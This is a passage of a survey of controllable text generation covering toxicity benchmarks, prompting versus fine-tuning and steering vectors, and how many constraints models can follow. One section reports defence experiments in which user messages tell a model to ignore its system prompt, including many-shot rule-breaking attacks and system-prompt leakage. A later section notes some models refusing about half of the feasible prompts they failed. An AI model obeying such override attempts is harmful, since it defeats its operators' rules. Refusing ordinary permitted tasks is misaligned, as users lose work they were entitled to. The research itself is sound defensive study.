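| Gemma 12B with examples | 0.643 | 0.585 |
| Step-by-step instructions added | 0.650 | 0.592 |
| After the final training round | 0.692 | 0.642 |

In their abstract, Dang and D'Elia attribute a gain of 0.081 to the examples, but this includes the effect of switching to a model three times as large. On the same model, examples raised the score by 0.022 for the first group of languages and lowered it by 0.015 for the second. The step-by-step instructions added 0.007, and the later rounds of training with more data added 0.042 and 0.050. Dang and D'Elia didn't test the adapters without the examples, so the total contribution of LoRA is unknown.

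The system came first in the automatic ranking for both groups. Its lead over the organisers' mT0 baseline was small for languages with human-written pairs, 0.685 to 0.675. It also generated three versions of each sentence and picked the best by comparing them with a reference rewrite, which a moderator wouldn't have. When the organisers rescored all entries with a language model trained on human preferences, the system dropped to third in both groups.

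Dang and D'Elia also read 150 outputs per language. About 30% of the Amharic rewrites were ungrammatical or meaningless. In French and Italian, some rewrites replaced a strong insult with a milder one, a word for "idiot". In Hebrew, where many of the posts were political, the system sometimes deleted legitimate criticism along with the abuse. Dang and D'Elia warn that such errors could silence the minorities and dissenters whom moderation is supposed to protect.

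### Newer models on the same tests

Non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts no longer distinguish well between good chat models. At the 1% toxicity probability that *DecodingTrust* reported in 2023, a test with 10,000 openings would produce about 100 failures. A better model with a true rate of 0.8% would produce about 80. The difference between the two counts typically varies by about 13 by chance, so the test could easily miss the improvement or even rank the better model lower. Changes in Perspective's scoring can shift the counts by much more than that.

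Newer base models also do well on some tests designed to elicit toxic text. Saglam and Kalogerias gave Qwen3-4B 1,402 prompts from AttaQ, a collection of adversarial questions, and generated three continuations for each. The model produced at least one toxic continuation for 1.6% of the prompts, compared with 10.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used only the difficult part of RealToxicityPrompts because toxicity on the rest was already low.

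The models still differ clearly on the difficult openings. With 25 continuations per opening and ordinary random sampling, Qwen3-4B produced toxic text at least once for 63.7% of them and GPT-2 Large for 99.1%. But sampling settings matter almost as much as the model. GPT-2's rate on the same openings was 63.9% in the main test, which used three continuations and a setting that makes the model choose its most likely words nearly every time.

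## Style and topic control on instruction-tuned models

Many of the toxicity experiments used base models, but instruction-tuned models are a fairer test of prompting. Researchers found that a plain prompt controlled style and topic better than guided decoding on these models, and that on larger ones it also beat the adapters they trained. This is weaker evidence against fine-tuning if the adapters were poorly trained, and later studies have found a smaller gap between prompting and fine-tuning.

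### Prompting compared with guided decoding

Ashok and Póczos released a test collection called ConGenBench and used part of it to compare prompts with guided decoding. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with about seven billion parameters. For toxicity, they used each method to generate one continuation for each of 50 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Three paid raters scored each continuation from 1 to 10 for how non-toxic it was.

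The zero-shot prompt was an instruction to continue the text and make it nontoxic, and the few-shot prompt added two examples. The competing methods included FUDGE, which multiplies the model's probabilities by a classifier's estimate, and NeuroLogic, which drafts the likely continuation after each candidate token and scores the draft. Reranking generates several complete outputs and keeps the one with the best classifier score. The table shows average ratings for instruction-tuned Mistral on five tasks.

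| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Exciting | Sensationalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.44 | 7.24 |
| Zero-shot prompt | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.53 | 7.20 |
| Few-shot prompt | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.55 | 7.04 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 7.03 | 6.93 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 6.97 | 7.18 |
| Reranking | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

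The zero-shot prompt beat guided decoding on all five tasks, though only barely on sensationalism. That task hardly separates the methods, since Mistral scored 7.08 without any instruction to be sensationalist. On toxicity, the best prompts for Falcon and MPT scored 7.76 and 7.83, also ahead of guided decoding.

ConGenBench didn't test fine-tuning. Ashok and Póczos tried prefix tuning on the sentiment task but dropped it after finding it resource-intensive and unsuccessful. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the UniDetox experiments, in which fine-tuning reduced toxicity and safety prompts mostly didn't.

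Guided decoding also had some disadvantages in this comparison. FUDGE and NeuroLogic relied on a classifier trained on labels from GPT-3.5. Ashok and Póczos chose each method's settings by reading five sample outputs on the sentiment task, and the methods might have done better with settings tuned for each task. Instruction tuning didn't help them. FUDGE scored 7.38 for non-toxicity on base Mistral and 7.35 on the instruction-tuned version.

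The human score is a weak reference point because the first author wrote all the human texts and the few-shot examples. The raters also used only part of the scale. Base Mistral scored 6.48 with no control, so less than 1.5 points separated it from a person deliberately avoiding toxic text.

The test also can't reveal much about rare failures, because it samples only one continuation per opening. If 2% of a model's outputs were toxic, a sample of 50 would contain no toxic outputs 36% of the time.

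Irony was harder. On two-sentence stories, the human scored 7.91, the zero-shot prompt 7.65 and the few-shot prompt 7.18. With the few-shot prompt, the model often finished its story and then invented and answered another writing task, which lowered its ratings. The examples in the printed prompt also leave out the word "ironic" after "Make the output", but the few-shot prompt for exciting stories has the same gap and worked well, so the missing word may not have mattered. Guided decoding was too slow to compare. FUDGE took 14 hours to write five stories, and NeuroLogic hadn't finished one after 24 hours.

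### Counting words, sentences and verbs

Ashok and Póczos also gave instruction-tuned Mistral hard constraints on the form of its output and used a program to check whether the output met them. For the RealToxicityPrompts openings, the table shows the share of outputs that met each constraint.

| Constraint | Zero-shot prompt | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 words | 78% | 8% |
| Exactly 5 words | 12% | 3% |
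| Exactly 10 words | 14% | 9% |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 88% | 50% |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 88% | 96% |
| Exactly 2 verbs | 0% | 0% |
| No pronouns | 100% | 100% |

The prompt made the output short but gave little control over its exact length. A model that followed only the instruction "write something short", with every length from 1 to 10 words equally likely, would produce exactly five words 10% of the time. Mistral did so only 12% of the time. On the four other sets of openings, its success rate ranged from 0% to 34%. Ashok and Póczos found that people could meet these constraints almost perfectly.

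The prompt's wording may have contributed. The length request in the printed template has the form "between [minimum] and [maximum] words", so a request for exactly five may have read "between 5 and 5 words".

The results for verbs and pronouns are less believable. Every method scored 0% for exactly two verbs and 0% for exactly one noun on all five sets of openings, although some outputs should have had the right number by chance. Nearly every method also scored 100% for avoiding pronouns, even though a published Mistral output from another task contains "we" and "ourselves". A faulty checker that almost never recognised a part of speech would produce this pattern, because it would count zero verbs, nouns and pronouns in nearly every text. The 0% for verbs is therefore poor evidence about what prompting can do, though the word counts don't have this problem.

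Averaging scores across soft and hard tasks can hide such differences. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents CoDI-Eval, which scores models separately on sentiment, topic, sentiment and topic together, toxicity, length and keywords, then ranks them by average accuracy. It has 4,060 instructions for toxicity and 1,000 for each of the other tasks. A model with 95% accuracy on five of the tasks and 40% on length would still average about 86%.

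The scoring also differs by task. Many different texts can pass the topic test, which only requires a classifier to give the topic a score above 0.5, but a request for an exact number of words allows no margin. Chen and colleagues found that even GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the strongest models they tested, had weak areas. They also had GPT-3.5 reword the instructions in many styles so that a model couldn't score well by responding to a single phrasing, whereas ConGenBench used one wording per task.

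### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) included fine-tuning, which ConGenBench lacked. In this benchmark, the model must answer an ordinary question while working in an unrelated concept, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". The study used two instruction-tuned Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two sets of 500 concepts for each.

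GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, whether it related to the question and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. In one published example, the question was about natural selection and the concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. The model wrote warmly about birds' beaks and received a 1 for the concept and a 2 for each of the others:

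3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5.

The ordinary average would be 1.67. A weak grade lowers the harmonic mean more, and a single 0 makes the score 0. An average score near 0.9 across answers can therefore come from a mixture of good answers and complete failures. For example, if 60% of answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0 because they left out the concept, the average would be 0.90.

Wu and colleagues tested full fine-tuning and two kinds of adapter, LoRA and LoReFT. LoRA adds a low-rank correction to some of the weight matrices, while LoReFT learns a small edit to the activations the model computes as it reads the prompt. They also tested sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of directions that researchers label with concepts. Adding a concept's direction to the activations steers the model toward that concept. The table shows the average overall scores.

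| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Prompting and LoReFT scored about the same on the smaller model. On the larger 9B model, prompting's score rose by half, LoReFT's rose slightly and LoRA's fell, so prompting's lead in the overall average comes entirely from that model.

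### Why the prompt did better

The larger model is probably better at following instructions, which directly helps prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, remark that the comparison can seem unfair because the developers had already trained the model to follow prompts. But users benefit from that training at no extra cost, so the comparison is still relevant to anyone choosing a method.

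The prompts were also better than an average user's. GPT-4o-mini wrote one for each concept and could include examples. The prompt for positive sentiment included instructions for bringing in the theme when the question was about the weather or work. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the training answers and graded the results. Any bias towards its own style could have helped both methods, so it doesn't obviously explain why prompting did better.

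More importantly, the prompt's author saw the same description of the concept as the grader, while the fine-tuned models had to infer the concept from 72 answers to ordinary questions. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to avoid copying words from the description into those answers. "References to rental services" is easy to state but harder to infer from examples, which might equally suggest business, travel or tools.

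The number of examples may not have been the main limitation. Wu and colleagues varied the amount of training data for ReFT-r1, a related method of their own, on ten concepts. Its scores stopped improving before the training data reached the full 144 examples available, half of which contained the concept. They didn't run this test for LoRA or LoReFT, and larger datasets with more varied answers could still help.

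The training answers were also a poor match for the test. GPT-4o-mini wrote them under instructions to include the concept even if the result was not fully coherent. But two of the three grades were for relevance and fluency, so the grader could penalise a model for learning to imitate those answers.

LoRA had a further disadvantage because AxBench applied it to only one kind of weight matrix in four layers, while developers commonly adapt many more matrices. AxBench gives good evidence that, on a 9B model, a detailed prompt beats a small adapter trained with few resources, but it gives little evidence of how well a carefully fine-tuned model would do.

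### Better training for the same task

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), from the same Stanford group, soon improved the trained methods. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* attributes the earlier methods' weakness to their training objective, which only rewards imitation. Its alternative, RePS, rewards the model for preferring an answer with the concept over one without it.

On Gemma-2-2B, LoRA trained with the new objective, RePS, overtook prompting, averaging 0.80 compared with 0.71. The same researchers also used better training settings, which raised LoRA's average on this model from 0.64 to 0.72 with the ordinary objective. About half of the total improvement therefore came from the settings rather than from RePS.

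Prompting still outperformed the trained methods on the larger models. On one set of concepts for Gemma-2-9B, the best RePS result was 0.89, compared with 1.08 for prompting and 0.78 for the original LoReFT. On the other set, RePS reached 0.76, no better than LoReFT's score in the original study. The table shows the results for two newer models, where the best trained method was a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to the model's activations in one layer.

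| Method | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Steering vector with RePS | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Steering vector with the ordinary objective | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| LoRA with RePS | 0.95 | 0.98 |

These tests used 100 concepts, revised data and much longer answers, so the scores aren't comparable with those for Gemma-2. The tests do show that the new objective made little difference to the steering vector on these models. The trained methods also had an advantage over the prompt, because Wu and colleagues tried several strengths for each concept on five questions, kept the best and tested it on five more.

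### Suppressing a concept under hostile prompts

The steering vector from the same training can also make a model avoid a concept when it is applied in reverse. Without any attack, prompting again worked better. On Gemma-3-27B, a system prompt telling the model to avoid the concept scored 1.26, compared with 1.03 for the RePS vector.

The ranking changed when the user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules that a program could check. On Gemma-3-12B, the defensive instruction scored 0.43 and the trained vector 0.87. On the 27B model, they scored 0.28 and 0.73. Moving the instruction to the end, after the user's message, lowered its scores to 0.17 and 0.14. On the two smaller Gemma-2 models, the trained vector beat the instruction at one layer and lost to it at another.

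The prompted defence weakened as the models grew, apparently because models that were better at following instructions also followed the attacker's more readily, as with InstructGPT. A steering vector isn't an instruction, so a user can't simply tell the model to disregard it.

Another attack filled the prompt with many questions and answers that broke the rule. On Gemma-3-12B, the trained vector held up much better than an instruction placed before the user's text and about as well as one placed after it. Placing the instruction last also made the model more likely to reveal the system prompt in its answer.

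A developer who trusts the users can therefore rely on a prompt, while one who expects attacks has a reason to add a trained defence. The defence somewhat reduces output quality in ordinary use, and its advantage was clear only on the two larger models.

### Results from 2026

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, improved the steering vector further by applying it to only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so it doesn't interfere while the model writes its answer. They also measured how much accuracy the model lost on a short version of GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, when it also had to include a concept.

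| Model | AxBench score, prompt | AxBench score, trained vector | Arithmetic, no steering | Arithmetic, prompt | Arithmetic, trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.698 | 0.803 | 79.0% | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 0.905 | 93.0% | 88.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.060 | 1.102 | 97.0% | 93.4% | 79.2% |

The trained vector beat the prompt by 0.04 on Qwen2.5-32B, so prompting doesn't always work better on large models. But that difference is small, and the test used only 100 concepts. The vector also lowered Qwen's arithmetic accuracy by about 18 percentage points, compared with fewer than 4 for the prompt. Applying a vector throughout the answer, as earlier studies did, lowered accuracy much further, to 6.9%.

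The result on Qwen also depended on input length. AxBench questions are short, averaging 13 tokens in a small set that Bao and colleagues used for Qwen. On the arithmetic inputs, which averaged about 1,000 tokens, prompting scored 1.47 for including the concept while answering properly, compared with 1.08 for the vector. But prompting was the weakest method when the user tried to suppress the concept in their message.

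Other work suggests that the original AxBench scores understated some trained methods. Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA's score when researchers choose and label the directions using human-tagged forum posts. The autoencoders still fell short of prompting.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained one constant vector for each layer, which they call a shift adapter. It scored 0.87 on AxBench with Gemma-2-2B, while a vector calculated from the difference between examples with and without the concept scored 0.21. Prompting scored 0.71 in the original AxBench study, though differences between the two set-ups could account for some of the gap between prompting and the shift adapter.

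Their wider experiments help explain why so little training can control style. On 18 models, they split the change LoRA makes into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. For traits such as a persona or an output language, the constant part alone kept 88% of LoRA's benefit. Most of the benefit also came from changing how the model processed the input. Across six reasoning and knowledge tasks, LoRA kept 83% of its gain when active only on the input tokens and 12% when active only on the answer. This may be why Bao and colleagues did not need to change how the model processed the answer.

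The effect of examples in a prompt varied more with the input than LoRA's effect did, and the part that stayed constant across inputs pointed in an almost unrelated direction to LoRA's. A prompt and an adapter can therefore produce the same style in different ways.

The constant part was useful beyond soft attributes, keeping 92% of LoRA's benefit for simple exact rules such as copying the input or returning its last word. It did worst, at 74%, on arbitrary rules that the model could learn only from the training examples, such as a letter cipher. This supports Petrov and colleagues' view that small interventions work best when the model already has the skill. On that view, the model's existing ability to follow a rule matters more than whether the rule is soft or hard.

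## Required words and the effect of adding more constraints

Large instruction-tuned models rarely miss a required word when the prompt lists only three or four. With a longer list, or with other rules in the same prompt, an output is much less likely to succeed, because missing one word or rule makes the whole output fail.

### Prompted models and smaller fine-tuned models

By 2023, prompting already did better than fine-tuning at including a few given words, but it did worse at counting words. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared prompted large models with smaller specialised ones on ten benchmarks. The table shows its results for keyword coverage on CommonGen and the share of texts with the requested topic or sentiment.

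| Model | Keyword coverage | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 88.9% | 63.4% | 76.5% |
| T5 (3 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 94.8% | 67.3% | 83.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, instruction only | 83.5% | 45.3% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA-7B with examples | 93.0% | 63.5% | 85.1% |
| ChatGPT, instruction only | 97.3% | 66.4% | 84.5% |
| ChatGPT with examples | 98.1% | 88.4% | 90.3% |

With an instruction alone, ChatGPT used more of the required words than either fine-tuned model. Adding examples improved its control of topic most. However, a classifier based on GPT-3.5, a close relative of ChatGPT, produced the topic and sentiment scores and may have been biased towards ChatGPT's texts. LLaMA-7B, a base model, needed the examples far more than ChatGPT did.

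The counting test gave the opposite result. The model received the start of a sentence, the required last word and a number between 2 and 10, and had to finish the sentence with exactly that many more words. For "This is a story about a young girl's", "town" and 5, a valid answer is "redemption in a small town".

| Model | Right number of words | Right last word | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned | 64% | 86% | 60% |
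| ChatGPT, instruction only | 41% | 74% | 36% |
| ChatGPT with 3 examples | 37% | 78% | 34% |
| Falcon-7B, instruction only | 13% | 42% | 8% |

Examples made ChatGPT slightly better at ending on the right word and slightly worse at writing the requested number of words. Sun and colleagues found that models copied the length of the examples, which led to errors when the requested number was different. ChatGPT's wrong answers were too short, and its success rate dropped from about 60% for five words to about 40% for six.

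Lorandi and Belz found a more extreme case where examples did harm. On two of their test sets, LLaMA2's control of keywords was very poor when the prompt contained examples but much better with an instruction alone.

ChatGPT did well on most of the freer tasks. Its story continuations fitted their openings at least as closely as GPT-2 XL's did, and its explanations of commonsense answers helped another model answer almost as accurately as the best human-written explanations did. The main difficulty in 2023 was keeping a running count. Sun and colleagues concluded more broadly that large models struggle with fine-grained hard constraints, but their own keyword scores don't support that.

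### The arithmetic of joint success

If a model meets each of k constraints with probability q, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability qᵏ. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as k increases.

| Reliability per constraint | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 | Most constraints with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 6 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13 |
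| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 68 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 692 |

Reducing the failure rate by a factor of ten therefore lets a model handle roughly ten times as many constraints. By the same formula, ChatGPT's keyword coverage of 97.3% would mean that about 90% of responses to four-word requests included all four words.

In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li and colleagues measured how often models included every required word. On the ordinary CommonGen sets of three to five words, GPT-4 did so in 95% of sentences, GPT-3.5 in 91%, LLaMA3-8B in 63% and the older LLaMA2-13B in 55%. GPT-3.5 reached only 65% in the adapter study by Lu and colleagues, which also required the words in a fixed order.

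Li and colleagues then drew words at random from the whole CommonGen vocabulary and made the lists longer. GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 98% with three words to 13% with 15.

The longer list can't explain this drop by itself. Fifteen words are five groups of three, so if GPT-3.5 had included each word as reliably as it did with three, it would have succeeded about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). If the words are independent, a 13% success rate means it included each one about 87% of the time (0.13^(1/15)), compared with 99.3% for three words. It therefore missed each word almost 20 times as often when the list was five times as long.

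Part of the reason may be that the writing task gets harder. Three random words usually fit into a natural sentence, but 15 may not, and a model that writes well may leave out the ones that don't belong. Kutomanov (2026) similarly objects in *Instruction Capacity* that, in most studies of this kind, the text becomes harder to write as the number of instructions rises.

Kutomanov's own test avoids this problem. The model copies a meaningless text and replaces certain words with others according to a list of rules. It doesn't have to compose anything, so a longer list doesn't make the words harder to fit together. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, or about 18 when the text was as dense as possible with words to replace. Reliability still fell as the list grew, so the number of rules has an effect of its own. But it fell much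 more slowly than GPT-3.5's did in the sentence task, which suggests that the difficulty of fitting the words together matters a lot. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

Longer texts leave more room for required words. Kutomanov describes IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which a model writes a business report containing between 10 and 500 given words. When 500 words were required, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. When many words were required, the models mostly failed by leaving some out.

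### Compound words and sampling settings

Some words are harder for models to include than others. Li and colleagues mixed 200 compound words, such as "jellyfish", with 200 random words and asked models to write sentences containing five of them each. GPT-4 included 58% of the compound words and 92% of the others. LLaMA2-13B included 35% and 74%.

The models often split a compound into its parts. One output for "courthouse", "build" and "attract" described a basketball player with a court built beside his house. Li and colleagues suggest that tokenization causes this, but they didn't test the idea by comparing single-token and multi-token compounds. They also report that GPT-4 split 42% of the compounds, the same share that it failed to include, so they may have counted every missing compound as a split one.

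Changing the sampling settings had little effect. Li and colleagues varied temperature, which controls how often less likely tokens are sampled, and two settings that exclude the least likely tokens. With ten required words, each model's average coverage changed by no more than four percentage points. These settings change how strongly sampling favors likely tokens, but they provide no information about which required words are still missing.

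Even so, a few percentage points of coverage can matter when the output needs all ten words. If misses were independent, 88% coverage would produce a complete sentence 28% of the time, and 91% coverage would do so 39% of the time. A developer who needs complete outputs should therefore compare settings by the share of outputs that meet every constraint.

### Adding the missing words in rounds

It is easier to include a few missing words than to get a long list right at the first attempt. Li and colleagues used this in a method they call divide and conquer, which involves no training:

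1. The model writes a text from the full list of words.
2. A program finds the words that are missing.
3. The model writes another text from the missing words alone.
4. The model merges the new text with the earlier one, and the process repeats until no words are missing or it reaches a set number of rounds.

They tried it on recipes that had to mention every ingredient in a list. All prompts included three examples.

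| Model | 5 ingredients | 10 ingredients | 15 ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 90% | 21% | 5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, divide and conquer | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 42% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5, divide and conquer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 80% | 45% |

The method made a small 2023 model much more reliable on long lists than GPT-4 was with a single attempt. GPT-3.5 did better with 15 ingredients than with 10, so the scores probably depended on which ingredients were chosen as well as how many.

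The recipes also show one way a model comes to omit required words. They tended to start with a sentence naming the dish, such as a lemon and garlic pasta. With five ingredients, this seemed to help because the opening gave the model a plan that could include all of them. With 15, the opening usually mentioned only a few, and the rest of the recipe followed from those.

Generating the whole text again and keeping a successful version, known as rejection sampling, helped much less. Suppose a model includes each of 15 words with probability 0.7. The chance that a text includes all 15 is 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of five independent attempts does so is only 2.4%. With divide and conquer, a word is still missing after five rounds only if the model misses it all five times, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. All 15 words are then present 96% of the time. In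 practice the method can do better, since each later round has fewer words to include.

This calculation assumes that merging never loses a word. The published algorithm checks each new text before the merge, so it wouldn't detect a word the model dropped while combining the two. The success rates suggest this seldom happened.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that merging may also make the text less coherent. Five volunteers rated 20 GPT-4o samples from each method, and coherence averaged 4.88 out of 5 with divide and conquer and 4.94 without. But the paper doesn't report ratings for LLaMA2-7B, a much weaker model that gained the most from the method. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the extra calls cost more.

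Welleck and colleagues' corrector also used a list of missing words, but they had to train it. A developer whose constraint is just a list of words can get much of the same benefit from a short program and a few more prompts.

### Combining different kinds of constraint

Real prompts often combine required words with rules about length, layout and banned terms. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 such constraints. The benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, uses 36 types of constraint, including an exact word count, a table of a given size, a banned letter and sentences that get steadily longer. One program checks every constraint, and another rejects contradictory combinations.

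The average share of constraints that the models kept was close to

r(k) = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹.

Each added constraint therefore lowered the rate for all of them to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The rate of complete success fell much faster. Over most of the range, each added constraint multiplied it by about 0.69, and it was below 4% with nine constraints.

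The table shows the share of constraints that several models kept, and the number at which their complete success first fell below 50%.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints | Complete success below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
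| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

For 12 of the 15 models, complete success fell below 50% at three constraints or fewer. Vasileva describes five or six constraints as a ceiling for reliable performance and compares it with the limits of human working memory. But the ceiling depends on which constraints are used, and the 36 types include some that few writers would ever need, such as sentences whose word counts form a palindrome. Many simple rules reach 98% reliability on their own. If each constraint stayed at 98%, complete success would not fall to about 50% until there were 34 constraints. That number is optimistic because reliability falls as constraints accumulate, but GPT-4o mini's 37 replacement rules are also evidence against a fixed limit of five or six.

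### How failures combine

With eight constraints, the models met 41% of them on average and met all eight in 5.7% of prompts. If each constraint had an independent 41% chance of being met in every prompt, the models would meet all eight in only 0.08% of prompts (0.41⁸).

One reason is that 41% is an average over strong and weak models. GPT-5.5's 80.2% gives 0.802⁸, or 17%, while a model at 41% contributes almost nothing. Applying the formula to each of the 15 models and averaging the results gives about 1.5%, most of it from GPT-5.5. This is nearly 20 times the first estimate.

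The remaining difference probably comes from failures that affect a whole response. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts they failed, and Vasileva counted these refusals as failures. A refusal breaks nearly every constraint at once. Suppose a model refuses half of its prompts and keeps each constraint 80% of the time in the rest. It keeps 40% of the constraints on average but keeps all eight in 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or 8.4%, of prompts.

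Vasileva nevertheless describes failures as nearly independent. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation (φ) between failing one constraint and failing the other was 0.067, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means the two constraints always fail together. The few high values, up to about 0.5, involved constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences fails both a rule about sentence count and a rule that the sentences' first letters spell a five-letter word.

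Most pairs of constraints are nearly independent in most models, but Vasileva took the median across models for each pair, which hides the few models that often refuse. Weak correlations also have a larger effect as constraints are added. In the beta-binomial, a common statistical model of correlated outcomes, a correlation of 0.067 raises the chance of keeping all eight constraints from 0.08% to 0.5%. Even GPT-5.5, which kept 85.8% of constraints in prompts with six, kept all six in at least 50% of those prompts, compared with the 40% that independence predicts.

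Vasileva found almost no interference between particular pairs of constraints, so avoiding certain pairs would do little to produce more complete outputs. Developers can instead improve completeness by getting the model to follow each constraint more reliably or by asking for fewer constraints.

### Effects of refusals and output format

The ranking of models in this study also depends on their use of answer tags, which has little to do with following constraints. Each model had to put its final text between these tags, and the program scored only that part. When the tags were missing, it scored the whole response, including any notes or reasoning, so a response could fail because its notes contained a forbidden letter, even if the final text was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags correctly only 47% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%.

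The limit on response length also had a large effect. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens per response. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with that limit and second with a limit of 16,384, which was used for its published score. In a separate test that allowed longer responses, DeepSeek's 50% point moved from three constraints to five. Models that reason at length before answering can run out of tokens, so the study's results partly reflect whether they had enough to finish.

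Mistakes by the checking programs matter less for words than for other rules. In an audit of an earlier version with 30 constraint types, Vasileva found no errors in the checkers for required or forbidden words. But about 27% of the sampled failures on a puzzle about putting items in order were correct answers in a format the checker couldn't read.

Using a language model as the judge can produce larger errors. Kutomanov summarises a study by Harada and colleagues, *When Instructions Multiply*, that gave models ten instructions at once. A judge model passed 65.7% of outputs on all ten, while a program passed only 21.3%.

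### Why required words hold up well

Required words were among the constraints least affected by additional constraints. The models included all the listed words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 80% of the time on average across all prompts with 1 to 12 constraints. For an exact number of sentences, compliance fell from 100% to an average of 54%. The models avoided forbidden words more reliably than they included required ones, averaging 90%.

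GPT-4o's success rates on single instructions followed a similar order. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports 98% for including keywords, 95% for avoiding forbidden words and 73% for writing a given number of sentences.

Vasileva explains the difference by how much a model has to keep track of while writing. A requirement to include "solar" is met once the word appears, and nothing later in the text can undo that. A rule that no word may appear twice can be broken at any point up to the last word, and each new word makes it harder to keep. Models often come close to keeping such rules. On the rule against repeating words, they scored 78.6% with partial credit but passed only 28.4% of the time. The gap between these two measures was only two percentage points for required words. Across all 36 types, a larger gap was associated with a faster decline (correlation −0.58).

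Models also prioritized required words when they couldn't follow every rule. Vasileva included prompts that are impossible to satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" but requires the word "telephone". In these direct conflicts, the models included the required words in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the letter ban in at most 7%.

Li and colleagues required more words in a single sentence, and GPT-3.5 fell from 98% to 13%. Vasileva kept the word list short, with a few words such as "solar", "carbon" and "wind" for an essay on energy, and added other kinds of rules. This difference may explain why her results held up better, though her models were also several generations newer. Together the results suggest that other rules in the prompt only moderately reduce a model's success with a short word list, while a long list of unrelated words in a short text causes many more failures. Neither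 study tested a long word list on 2026 models.

### The order of the constraints

Studies disagree about whether the order of constraints in a prompt matters. Li and colleagues gave models lists of 3 to 20 words, with 100 lists of each length, and shuffled each list 20 times. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13B more often included words from the start of the list, while LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B more often included those near the end. But they also present a chart of LLaMA3-8B's results as an example of coverage falling from the first position to the last, which contradicts their finding for that model.

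Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found that their order had almost no effect on success. At each number of constraints, the average correlation between position and success had a magnitude of 0.029, and its sign varied with the number of constraints.

Pooling the models may explain part of this disagreement, because opposite biases in different models cancel out. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on prompts with up to 20 constraints and again found that some favoured early constraints and others late ones. However, its measure could exaggerate a preference for early positions. It averages success at the first position over all prompts, but success at the twentieth only over prompts with 20 constraints, where success is lower at every position. Vasileva avoids this problem by comparing positions among prompts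 with the same number of constraints.

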